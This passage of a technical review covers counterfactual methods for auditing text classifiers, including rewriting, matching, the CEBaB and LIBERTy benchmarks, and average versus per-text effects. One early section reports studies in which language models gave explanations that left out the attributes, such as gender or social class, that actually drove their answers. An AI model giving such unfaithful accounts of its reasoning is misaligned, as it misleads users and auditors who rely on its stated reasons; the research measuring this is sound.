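Language models can also explain their answers in words, and rewrites can test whether those explanations are true. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

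In their general method, Matton and colleagues have GPT-4o list the attributes in a question and rewrite the question with each attribute replaced or removed. The model under study answers every version 50 times. The researchers measure an attribute's effect by how far the distribution of answers shifts after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation, across its attributes, between an attribute's effect and how often it appears in the model's explanations. A model therefore scores 1 if attributes appear in its explanations in proportion to their effects. Because a question has only a few attributes, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions, assuming that similar attributes have effects of similar size.

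They tested three models, all now old, on 30 questions designed to elicit social stereotypes and 30 medical exam questions. The table gives the average scores, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

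The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual questions reveal failures. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose and explained that the question was ambiguous. Its explanations always discussed the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When a rewrite left out the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of social class had apparently made it cautious, and its explanations left out this reason.

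In a medical question about a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never mentioned her mental state on arrival, although this attribute had the largest effect, at 0.32. The rewrite may have caused part of that effect, because the sentence that describes her as alert and oriented also says she is anorexic, and removing the first detail could easily alter the second. As with flip rates, random sensitivity to wording also adds to every effect, probably most where the rewrite changes the most words.

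In a related test, models write counterfactuals for their own answers. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had models revise a maths problem so that their answer would become a given number. Most of the models gave that number as their answer to the revised problem less than 10% of the time.

### Checking a rewrite without the true counterfactual

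An auditor can use the attribute predictors from matching to discard rewrites in which a confounding attribute appears to have changed. The predictors will also flag some perfect rewrites, and discarding these changes the population of reviews if the predictors make more mistakes on some kinds of review than on others. The predictors can't check attributes that nobody labelled, but a short program can compare length, spelling mistakes and formatting before and after the rewrite.

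Another language model can judge the rewrites. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a second instance of Llama 3 scores the original and rewritten transcripts on qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and flags invented figures. But a judge of the same kind as the writer may miss the same changes the writer does. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their chains, where one model writes, labels and judges. To address it, they suggest human audits and checking whether several models agree.

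Comparing several rewrites of the same text reveals only some errors. If a classifier gives five rewrites of a review widely different scores, any one of them is a poor basis for estimating the effect for that review. But even if the scores are similar, they can all be wrong in the same way, for example because the language model corrected the spelling in every rewrite. Comparing rewrites from different language models is a better check, although these models may all tend to tidy the text.

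Rewriting a text twice, first to change the studied attribute and then to restore it, can also reveal unwanted changes. If the language model changed only that attribute each time, the final texts should have the same distribution of scores as the originals. Reber and colleagues found that the scores shifted when they did this for sentiment, which shows that other features had changed. Matching scores would not rule out such changes, because the second rewrite can undo an unwanted change made by the first.

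Paraphrases provide another baseline. Yang and colleagues recommend matching each paraphrase to the edit so that both change the same share of the words, because larger paraphrases change more answers. On a question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered about 5% of the text, and 14% when paraphrases altered 60%. Yang and colleagues used this baseline to repeat an earlier study of how language models respond to a patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests found a larger effect than paraphrasing, all for colourful language on the smaller of two models. Small real effects may have gone undetected because the study had only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase can alter the meaning.

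Reber and colleagues point out that people can usually see whether the studied attribute has changed but are worse at noticing unintended changes. It may help to show reviewers the original and the rewrite without naming the studied attribute and ask them to list every difference. Even if they find no unintended change in a random sample of 100 rewrites, up to about 3% of all rewrites could contain one, at 95% confidence.

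## How the methods compare on human-written and simulated counterfactuals

Researchers have compared several families of methods on two benchmarks, CEBaB and LIBERTy. Machine rewrites had lower errors than matching on CEBaB, where human editors wrote the counterfactual texts, but higher errors on LIBERTy, where the counterfactual texts come from a simulation.

### The 2022 comparison on CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues tested seven methods: label matching, the difference in means, the S-Learner (a regression on the attribute labels), INLP and CausaLM (which both remove an attribute from the representation), TCAV, and ConceptSHAP.

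TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the representations of texts with an attribute from those of texts without it. It takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the attribute's direction, and scores a text by how fast the prediction changes as the text's representation moves in that direction.

ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for a classifier's performance among a set of attributes. Each attribute's share is its average contribution to performance when it is added to every possible combination of the others.

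The table gives the errors for a BERT classifier that predicts five star ratings. The last column is the mean of the three distances. The random baseline returns the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
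| Difference in means | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random baseline | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

Abraham and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Label matching did best overall, but its lead over the S-Learner was small, and both methods had an error of 0.62 when averaged over the four classifiers and three distances. The S-Learner had the lower L2 error for all four classifiers, while label matching had the lower norm difference for three.

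Label matching led more clearly when the classifiers predicted only whether a review was positive or negative. Its L2 error was between 0.18 and 0.20, compared with 0.31 or 0.32 for the S-Learner. Such a classifier probably gives most reviews a probability near 0 or 1, so an edit either barely changes the prediction or reverses it. Label matching can reproduce that pattern because it takes the difference between two real predictions, while a smooth regression tends to return an intermediate value.

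### Unequal access to information

Label matching and the S-Learner used the direction of the requested change, such as "food from negative to positive", and predicted labels for all four aspects. The difference in means used only the direction. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM used neither.

BERT's rating rises by 0.82 stars on average when an editor adds praise for the food to a review that doesn't mention it, and falls by 1.00 when an editor adds criticism instead. A method that ignores whether the edit adds praise or criticism must give the same estimate for both. Any estimate between −1.00 and +0.82 is off by 0.91 stars on average across these two cases.

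TCAV returns the same slope for a given text whichever change is being estimated, so an estimate that points the right way for one change will point the wrong way for its opposite. This could explain why TCAV's cosine distance was no better than random. The slope is also a rate of change, so L2 error and norm difference compare it with a quantity on a different scale.

INLP and CausaLM have a related problem because they can only estimate the effect of removing an attribute. If a review never mentions the food, there is nothing to remove, so a perfect erasure would leave the prediction unchanged. The benchmark still scores that estimate of zero effect against the effect of adding praise or criticism.

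The comparison is a fair guide to what works in practice, because an auditor who can train attribute predictors has the same information as label matching. It is weaker evidence that representations are poorly suited to estimating effects. Abraham and colleagues suggested extending INLP to use the direction and the labels. Lemberger and Saillenfest later took a step toward this with their counterfactual representations, which switch an attribute to a chosen value.

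Abraham and colleagues also suggested that INLP matched the best methods on cosine distance because it works directly on the original classifier, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. Results for the other classifiers give this explanation little support. INLP also works directly on GPT-2, but its cosine distance there was 1.00, compared with 0.82 for CausaLM.

### Rewriting takes the lead

A year later, Gat and colleagues found that machine rewrites had much lower errors than any form of matching. A single rewrite by ChatGPT, prompted with three worked examples, had an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method, which used their learned matching space.

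They did not rerun the other methods from 2022, because label matching had already beaten them. Since the S-Learner had roughly tied with label matching, a comparison between it and rewriting has to combine results from separate papers. This seems reasonable for BERT, where label matching had a mean error of 0.62 in the 2022 study and 0.61 in the 2023 one. The published figures for BERT then give this order:

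| Method | Mean error for BERT |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT rewrite with three examples | 0.32 |
| Stand-in model trained on human edits | 0.35 |
| Stand-in model trained on matched pairs | 0.49 |
| Learned matching space | 0.55 |
| Label matching | 0.61–0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.64 |

The stand-in models are the input-token versions from Wu and colleagues. The best one trained without human edits had an error about halfway between those of rewriting and label matching.

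### How LIBERTy produces a counterfactual

In January 2026, Toker and colleagues published LIBERTy, a benchmark whose counterfactual texts come from a fully specified simulation. They wrote an equation for each attribute, which sets its value from the attributes that influence it and a random noise term. In the disease data, for example, the severity of a headache is

$$H = \mathrm{round}\big(0.7\,M + 0.4\,S + 0.3\,L + 0.3\,N + \varepsilon\big)$$

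where *M* is 1 if the patient has migraine, *S* is 1 if the patient has sinusitis, *L* is sensitivity to light, *N* is nasal congestion and ε is the noise. Symptoms take the values 0 (absent), 1 (mild) and 2 (strong), and the equation cuts off results outside that range.

Suppose a migraine patient has strong sensitivity to light, no congestion and a noise value of 0.3. The sum is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6, which rounds to a strong headache. The benchmark then produces a counterfactual in four steps:

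1. Keep every noise value, along with the persona and the template for the text.
2. Set the studied attribute to its new value, here no sensitivity to light.
3. Recompute every attribute that depends on it. The sum for the headache is now 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the headache becomes mild.
4. Have the language model GPT-4o write the text again from the new list of values.

The reference effect is the classifier's score for the new post minus its score for the old one. It is a total effect because it includes the response to the milder headache.

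The three datasets simulate decisions with high stakes:

| Dataset | Text | Prediction | Attributes | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and a personnel officer | No, verbal or physical violence | 7, such as age, department and seniority | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement for a job application | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 8, such as race, education and experience | 998 |

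Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and found that they conveyed, on average, 94% of the attribute values given to GPT-4o. The forum posts conveyed 100% and the job applications 85%. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive attributes. The raters also scored how plausibly each pair of texts could come from the same person in two parallel worlds, giving an average of 4.4 out of 5.

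Toker and colleagues trained three classifiers on the simulated data: DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 model. They also prompted two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, without training them. They tested eight explanation methods: rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro, five kinds of matching, erasure with LEACE, and ConceptSHAP with attribute directions from TCAV. They did not test the S-Learner, stand-in models or a learned matching space.

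### Scores on LIBERTy

Besides the estimation error, Toker and colleagues measured order-faithfulness on individual texts. For two attribute changes to the same text, they subtracted one vector of effects from the other, then did the same with the estimates. The score is the share of entries whose signs match in the two difference vectors. If the true difference is (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) and the estimated one is (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), two of the three signs match, so the score is 0.67. Random signs would score about 0.5 on average.

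The table shows averages over the datasets and classifiers. The last column shows how well each method ranks the attributes by their average effect. An auditor would use this kind of ranking to describe the classifier as a whole.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness, single texts | Order-faithfulness, average effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder tuned to the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
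| Matching, attribute probabilities (ConVecs) | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Label matching | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, Sentence Transformer | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching, untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | – | – | 0.41 |

On single texts, rewriting and LEACE ranked attribute changes no better than random signs would. ConceptSHAP ranks attributes only for a whole dataset, and its rankings were worse than random.

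The figures for LEACE cover only the disease data and the three trained classifiers, because Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only where an attribute can be absent. On the same data and classifiers, the error was 0.59 for rewriting, 0.46 for label matching and 0.29 for the tuned encoder. LEACE was therefore only slightly worse than rewriting overall, and for T5 it did better, with an error of 0.46 compared with 0.54.

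Toker and colleagues also published each method's three most important attributes for three combinations of dataset and classifier. They write that every method missed at least one of the true top three, which is correct across all the published cases together, although the tuned encoder identified all three for DeBERTa on the disease data. Rewriting missed one attribute in each of its three cases.

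For GPT-4o on the job applications, the three most important attributes were work experience, education and race. The top three from rewriting included socioeconomic status instead of race, and the top three from the tuned encoder included age instead. An auditor who relied on either list would have overlooked the effect of race on the hiring decisions.

### What the classifiers responded to

Researchers can also use the counterfactual texts to measure how strongly a classifier responds to each attribute, without an explanation method. For each text, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the label probabilities, then average these sums over all texts. For the two datasets in which the attributes determine the true label, they also simulated the effect on that label. The table shows some of these effects.

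| Attribute | DeBERTa | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Violence: gender | 1.19 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Violence: department | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| CV: race | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| CV: gender | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CV: education | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
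| CV: experience | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen learned the simulated effects best. This holds for the violence data, where its effects differed from the true ones by an average of 0.10 over the seven attributes, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. On the job applications, DeBERTa was closer, at 0.18 compared with 0.22, though it still greatly underused work experience.

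They also report that the two prompted models respond less to race, gender and age, and suggest that developers reduced this sensitivity in training after the models had learned to predict text. GPT-4o's responses only partly fit that explanation. On the violence data, it responded more strongly to race than any other classifier did, possibly in part because the prompt listed race among the factors "known to be linked" to violence. On the job applications, it responded only half as strongly to education as the true label did, so its weak responses were not limited to demographic attributes.

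The figure for race on the job applications is a total effect, so it is not a clear measure of bias either. Race influences education in the simulation, so a classifier that ignored race but rewarded education would still have a positive score for race.

Llama 3.1's responses to the seven attributes in the violence data all fell between 0.21 and 0.23. A nurse's gender, department and type of licence seem unlikely to affect a model's predictions equally. Most of this response more likely comes from changes in wording, because GPT-4o rewrites the whole interview for each counterfactual and absolute changes don't cancel out.

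### Why rewriting lost its lead

On CEBaB, rewriting had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for label matching with one match. On LIBERTy the order reversed, with an error of 0.55 for rewriting and 0.45 for label matching with three matches. The absolute scores depend on the classifiers and the sizes of the effects, but the reversal seems to come more from rewriting doing worse than from matching doing better.

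The best-performing method had an advantage because its encoder and one of the classifiers under study are both DeBERTa models tuned to predict the label. The table gives the error for each classifier, averaged over the three datasets.

| Classifier under study | Rewriting | Label matching | Tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| T5 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
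| Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The tuned encoder's lead over label matching falls from 0.22 for DeBERTa to 0.05 for GPT-4o, so the resemblance probably explains much of the encoder's success. It cannot explain the reversal, because label matching does not use this encoder and still beat rewriting for every classifier. Rewriting had the lowest error in one case, GPT-4o on the job applications, at 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the tuned encoder and 0.58 for label matching.

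The tuned encoder's success is also surprising because, on CEBaB, embeddings trained to predict the rating did no better than random matching. Toker and colleagues describe their matching results as similar to those of Gat and colleagues, but the two papers' results for this method are opposite, and neither paper explains the difference.

#### Mediating attributes

CEBaB measures direct effects and LIBERTy measures total effects, so a rewriter that changes only the studied attribute will have a higher error on LIBERTy.

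This explains some errors but probably not the reversal. Label matching has the same problem, since it also holds the mediating attributes fixed. Rewriting also had its largest error, 0.67, on the disease data, where only two of the seven symptoms affect another symptom. Its errors were 0.47 and 0.52 on the other two datasets, which have many more mediating attributes.

A test of four prompts on the job applications points the same way. Toker and colleagues used the three trained classifiers and obtained these errors:

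| Instruction to the rewriter | Error |
|---|---|
| Change only the studied attribute | 0.59 |
| Keep the confounding attributes fixed and let the named mediating attributes respond | 0.57 |
| Keep the confounding attributes fixed | 0.55 |
| Consider all the attributes, some of which may need to change too | 0.54 |

Toker and colleagues describe the prompt that names the mediating attributes as the best and use it in their main comparison, although two other prompts had lower errors in their table. They label the prompt with the lowest error "Fix All", but its printed text lets linked attributes change. The choice of prompt made little difference to that comparison, since label matching had an error of 0.40 on the same data and classifiers.

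#### Edited and regenerated references

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to CEBaB's human edits, which they believe favor rewriting because it imitates human editors. But rewriting also beat matching on Gat and colleagues' stance-detection benchmark, where GPT-4 wrote the reference texts. GPT-4 wrote them by editing the test tweets, whereas GPT-4o writes LIBERTy's texts anew from a list of attributes. This suggests that whether the reference texts are edited or regenerated matters more than whether a person wrote them. The evidence is limited because matching on the stance-detection benchmark could use only tweets on other subjects.

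A simple calculation shows why regenerating a text can reverse the ranking. Suppose a classifier's score is a function of the attributes plus a random contribution from the wording, independent across texts with a standard deviation of 0.1. We compare a perfect rewrite, which changes the attribute and keeps the rest of the wording, with the average of three matches that have the right attributes.

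| How the reference text arises | Typical error of the perfect rewrite | Typical error of three matches |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the original | 0 | 0.115 |
| A model writes a new text | 0.141 | 0.115 |

If the reference is an edit, it has the same wording contribution as the original, as does the perfect rewrite, so the two contributions cancel. If the reference is a new text, it has its own wording contribution, and the rewrite's error is the difference between two independent contributions, 0.1 × √2. Averaging several perfect rewrites would not reduce this error, because they all keep the original's wording. The error for the matches is 0.1 × √(1 + 1/3) with either kind of reference, because their wording contributions are independent of the reference's.

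LIBERTy falls between these two cases, because the fixed persona and template preserve part of the wording. In one published pair, only a slight general weakness is removed from the attributes. The new post no longer mentions fatigue, but it adds that the writer finds "deep fulfillment" in helping patients and struggles to match the "youthful energy" of a niece and nephew. A classifier could respond to either addition, and no rewriter could have predicted them.

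Whether the rewrite is wrong in such a case depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor is asking how the classifier would score this application with one detail changed, the wording should stay the same, and an edited reference is the right standard. If the auditor is asking how the applicant would have fared had that attribute been different from the start, the wording could change too, and a regenerated text is closer to the right standard.

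#### The disease data

If random differences in wording fully explained why rewriting scored lower than matching, rewriting would catch up on average effects, where these differences largely cancel. It did so on the violence data. Rewriting had an order-faithfulness of 0.58 for single texts and label matching had 0.71, but for average effects the scores were 0.77 and 0.78. On the job applications, the gap narrowed from 0.14 to 0.09. On the disease data, it did not narrow. The scores were 0.36 and 0.69 for single texts and 0.48 and 0.84 for average effects.

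The rewrites of the forum posts therefore seem to contain a systematic error. One possible cause is how the posts handle absent symptoms. In the published example, GPT-4o's list contains only the patient's symptoms, so nothing prompts a post to mention the others. A rewriter that has to make dizziness absent may instead write "I haven't felt dizzy", and a classifier may respond differently to a denial than to no mention of the symptom. Matching avoids this problem because its candidates come from the same simulation as the reference texts. Toker and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an auditor could by comparing rewrites that deny the symptom with rewrites that leave it out.

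## What an average effect says about a single prediction

On LIBERTy, every method that Toker and colleagues tested on both average effects and effects on single texts ranked the average effects more accurately. But a correct average can still be wrong for every text it covers. If praise for the food raises a classifier's score by 0.4 in half of all reviews and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, the average effect is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, although the praise changes every prediction. A hiring classifier could produce this pattern by favouring women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, and an auditor who saw only the average would conclude that the classifier ignores gender.

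### Three summaries of the same effects

An auditor can summarise individual effects in at least three ways. The signed mean is the average of the effects with their plus and minus signs kept. The size of the mean is the signed mean without its sign. The mean of the sizes is the average after dropping the sign from each text's effect. The table shows all three for four invented classifiers.

| Effects on the texts | Signed mean | Size of the mean | Mean of the sizes |
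|---|---|---|---|
| Every score falls by 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One score in ten falls by 0.8 and the rest stay the same | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Half the scores rise by 0.4 and half fall by 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Half rise by 0.04 and half fall by 0.04, because the wording changed | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The average size of the changes is always at least as large as the size of the average change, and the two are equal only if all the changes point the same way. The average size shows the cancellation in the third row, but it also counts the random changes in the fourth. None of the three summaries distinguishes the first two rows. An applicant whose prediction drops by 0.8 is in a very different position from one whose prediction drops by 0.08, so an audit should also report how many decisions change.

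Feder and colleagues define the quantity behind CausaLM as the size of the mean and then compute the mean of the sizes. Their definition is on the left and their estimator on the right:

$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[f_{\mathrm{O}}(X)] - \mathbb{E}[f_{\mathrm{CF}}(X)] \big\rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \big\lVert f_{\mathrm{CF}}(x_i) - f_{\mathrm{O}}(x_i) \big\rVert_1$$

On the left, opposite changes in different texts cancel before the double bars remove the signs. On the right, nothing cancels between texts.

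This is why random disagreements between CausaLM's two separately trained classifiers inflate its estimates of small effects. Suppose a two-label classifier ignores an attribute, but retraining it shifts each label's probability at random, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average absolute shift is then about 0.024 per label, or 0.048 summed over both labels, and testing more texts does not reduce it. Averaging the signed shifts before taking absolute values would instead give a total of about 0.0015 over 1,000 texts. Noise of this kind could produce most of CausaLM's estimate of 0.046 for race in the balanced data.

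The measured effects also average the sizes of changes, so they have the same weakness. Gender had an effect of 0.086 in the balanced data, and Feder and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's representation contains information about gender that affects its predictions. But they built each counterfactual with a name drawn at random from a list, so some of the 0.086 may reflect responses to particular names. Replacing "Sara" with another woman's name and measuring the change would show how much.

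Abraham and colleagues define an "absolute" average effect that is closer to the second summary. They average over the texts first, take the absolute value of each average, and then average over the possible label changes. For food, the three label changes shifted BERT's ratings by an average of 1.90, 1.00 and 0.82 stars, so the absolute effect is 1.24 stars. With absolute values, a change from negative to positive doesn't cancel its reverse, but opposite effects in different reviews still cancel.

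### One estimate for every text

The difference in means gives every text the same estimate for a given change of label, so its error on CEBaB tests how well an average describes individual reviews. The table compares this error with those of a random guess and two methods that use the text, all for the BERT classifier with five star ratings. The last row is the input-token version of the stand-in model from *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*.

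| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Difference in means, the same for every text | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner, the same for texts with identical labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Stand-in model trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The difference in means improves on the random guess by 43% as much as the stand-in model does in cosine distance, 24% as much in L2 error, and only 12% as much in norm difference. The average is thus a better guide to the direction of an individual effect than to its size. The results for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the LSTM are similar, with the difference in means having an L2 error only 0.10 to 0.13 below that of the random guess.

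Some of this error comes from confounding, because the difference in means is not the true average effect. Abraham and colleagues did not test the true average as an estimate for every text, but a calculation for a classifier with two labels suggests that it would also do badly. Suppose that one edit in five moves all the probability from one label to the other, a change with a length of √2 = 1.41, and that the other four change nothing. The true average then has a length of 0.28. Used as the estimate for every text, it is off by 0.28 in four cases out of five and by 1.13 in the fifth, an average error of 0.45. Estimating no effect for every text gives a lower average error, 0.28, although it is wrong about the average effect.

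The published errors for two-label classifiers are close to these figures. The difference in means had an L2 error of 0.50 or 0.51 for all four classifiers. TCAV's error was between 0.29 and 0.31, although its directions were no better than random. This suggests that its estimates were close to zero. A low average distance from the individual effects is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything.

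The two-label results also show how often the average effect has the wrong direction. With two labels, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the cosine distance for an edit is 0 if the direction is right and 2 if it is wrong. The difference in means had average distances between 0.58 and 0.70, so its direction was wrong for 29% to 35% of the edits. Label matching did slightly worse, at 35% to 39%. Many of these errors probably come from edits that barely changed the prediction, where the direction of the change is close to random.

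These scores are a poor guide to how well a method estimates averages. Abraham and colleagues define a separate error for that purpose, the distance between a method's mean estimate and the mean measured effect, but did not evaluate the methods on it. If a method overestimates half the effects by 0.3 and underestimates the rest by 0.3, its error for the average is zero. An auditor who needs only an average might reasonably choose such a method over one with smaller individual errors that are all in the same direction.

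### Redundancy, necessity and sufficiency

An individual effect can be zero even for a word that matters. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains at least one word of strong praise. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", deleting either adjective alone doesn't change the prediction because the other is enough, but deleting both reverses it.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this dilution in Kindle book reviews. The paper estimated the average effect of positive words on a review's sentiment, grouped by how many more positive than negative words the rest of the sentence contained. A positive word had an average effect of 0.547 when there was no surplus and 0.239 when there was a surplus of three positive words. For negative words, the effect shrank from −0.493 to −0.207. Cheng and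 colleagues use such estimates to separate words that affect sentiment from words that only accompany it. A threshold on the average effect could wrongly discard a word like "excellent" because reviewers often use it alongside other praise.

They propose two probabilities from Pearl's work instead. The probability of necessity is the probability that a text's sentiment would have been different without the word, given that the text contains the word and has a certain sentiment. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the word would have changed the sentiment, given that the text lacks the word and has the opposite sentiment.

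Nobody observes the same text both with and without the word, so the two probabilities require an extra assumption, called monotonicity. For a positive word, this means that adding it never turns a positive text negative. If *T* is 1 when the word is present and *Y* is 1 when the sentiment is positive, the formulas for texts in the same context are

$$\mathrm{PN} = 1 - \frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid T{=}0)}{P(Y{=}1 \mid T{=}1)}, \qquad \mathrm{PS} = 1 - \frac{P(Y{=}0 \mid T{=}1)}{P(Y{=}0 \mid T{=}0)}$$

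Suppose a classifier labels 70% of texts with the word positive and 40% of comparable texts without it. The average effect is 0.3. Under monotonicity, meaning that adding the word never turns a positive prediction negative, the probability of necessity is 1 − 0.4/0.7 = 0.43 and the probability of sufficiency is 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Without monotonicity, the same data are consistent with any probability of necessity from 0.43 to 0.86 and any probability of sufficiency from 0.5 to 1.

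Necessity divides the average effect by the share of positive texts among those with the word, and sufficiency divides it by the share of negative texts among those without it. Only sufficiency corrects for redundancy. In a context without other praise, "excellent" might raise the probability of positive sentiment from 0.4 to 0.9, which gives a necessity of 0.56 and a sufficiency of 0.83. Next to "marvelous", it might raise the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98. The effect and the necessity are then both 0.03, but the sufficiency is 0.6, because the word cuts the probability of negative sentiment from 0.05 to 0.02.

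Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that negation can break monotonicity, as in "not excellent". Opposite effects can then cancel in estimates of these probabilities too. If a word turns 20% of texts positive and another 20% negative, and half of all texts are positive with or without it, the formula gives a necessity of zero, but the true value is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

To test their approach, they ranked words by a weighted sum of the two probabilities and trained sentiment classifiers to rely on the highest-ranked words. They tested each classifier on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Their method was the most accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons, usually by a small margin. When they varied the weights, it worked best with equal weights on necessity and sufficiency. This is indirect evidence for the estimates, since a ranking of words can be useful for training even if the probabilities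 behind it are wrong.

An auditor of an existing classifier has an easier task, because they can run the classifier on the text with the word deleted. They don't need to assume monotonicity if the edited text is a good counterfactual. Redundancy remains a problem, for attributes as well as words. Suppose a hiring classifier starts at a score of 0.9, subtracts 0.3 for women and 0.3 for applicants without a degree, and rejects everyone below 0.7. A woman without a degree scores 0.3. Changing her gender or adding a degree raises her score to 0.6, so neither change alone reverses the rejection. An auditor who looked only at decisions would miss the effect of gender, which appears when the auditor compares scores or changes both attributes together.

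Bjøru and colleagues point out a further difficulty with changing attributes that have more than two values. If changing the food verdict from positive to negative lowers a review's predicted rating, criticism of the food is sufficient to lower it. But the praise may not have been necessary for the original rating, because the classifier might have given the same rating to a review that did not mention the food. Testing both a negative verdict and no mention of the food would show whether the praise was necessary.

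### Populations and subgroups

An average effect depends on both the classifier and the population of texts. If the classifier in the opening example is applied to a new collection in which praise adds 0.4 for 80% of the reviews and subtracts 0.4 for the rest, its average effect rises from 0 to 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though the classifier has not changed.

Feder and colleagues' experiment with review topics is an example of such dependence. They planted a modest correlation between sentiment labels and the topic most typical of book reviews, then estimated that topic's effect on a sentiment classifier. The estimate was 0.656 on book reviews, 0.181 on film reviews, 0.176 on DVD reviews, 0.154 on electronics reviews and 0.137 on kitchen appliance reviews. The unweighted average of these estimates is 0.26, which is far from all five. No true effects are available for topics, and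 noise may inflate all five estimates, but it is unlikely to explain why the estimate for book reviews is more than three times as large as any of the others.

Reporting effects by subgroup falls between reporting one average and estimating an effect for each text. The S-Learner does this when it gives texts with the same labels the same estimate. On CEBaB, its L2 error was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the difference in means, although some of that gain probably came from its adjustment for the other aspects. *Text Embedding as Treatment* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups similar contexts by their embeddings and estimates the effect of each word within each group. This could separate contexts in which a word has opposite effects, if the embeddings put them in different groups.

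Bjøru and colleagues define subgroups by the classifier's prediction as well as by attributes. An auditor could take all rejected applicants without a degree and ask how often changing their gender would have led to an invitation. The subgroup's result is the average of the individual results, so this approach requires a counterfactual for each applicant.

Smaller groups make the estimates noisier. If measured effects vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 1,000 texts has a standard error of 0.013. Splitting the texts into 40 groups of 25 raises the standard error to 0.08 per group. At the usual 5% significance level, we would expect about two of the 40 groups to show a significant effect even if the attribute affected none of them. An auditor can reduce these false positives by choosing a few groups before seeing the results. Opposite effects can still cancel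 within a group.

### Measuring the effect for one text

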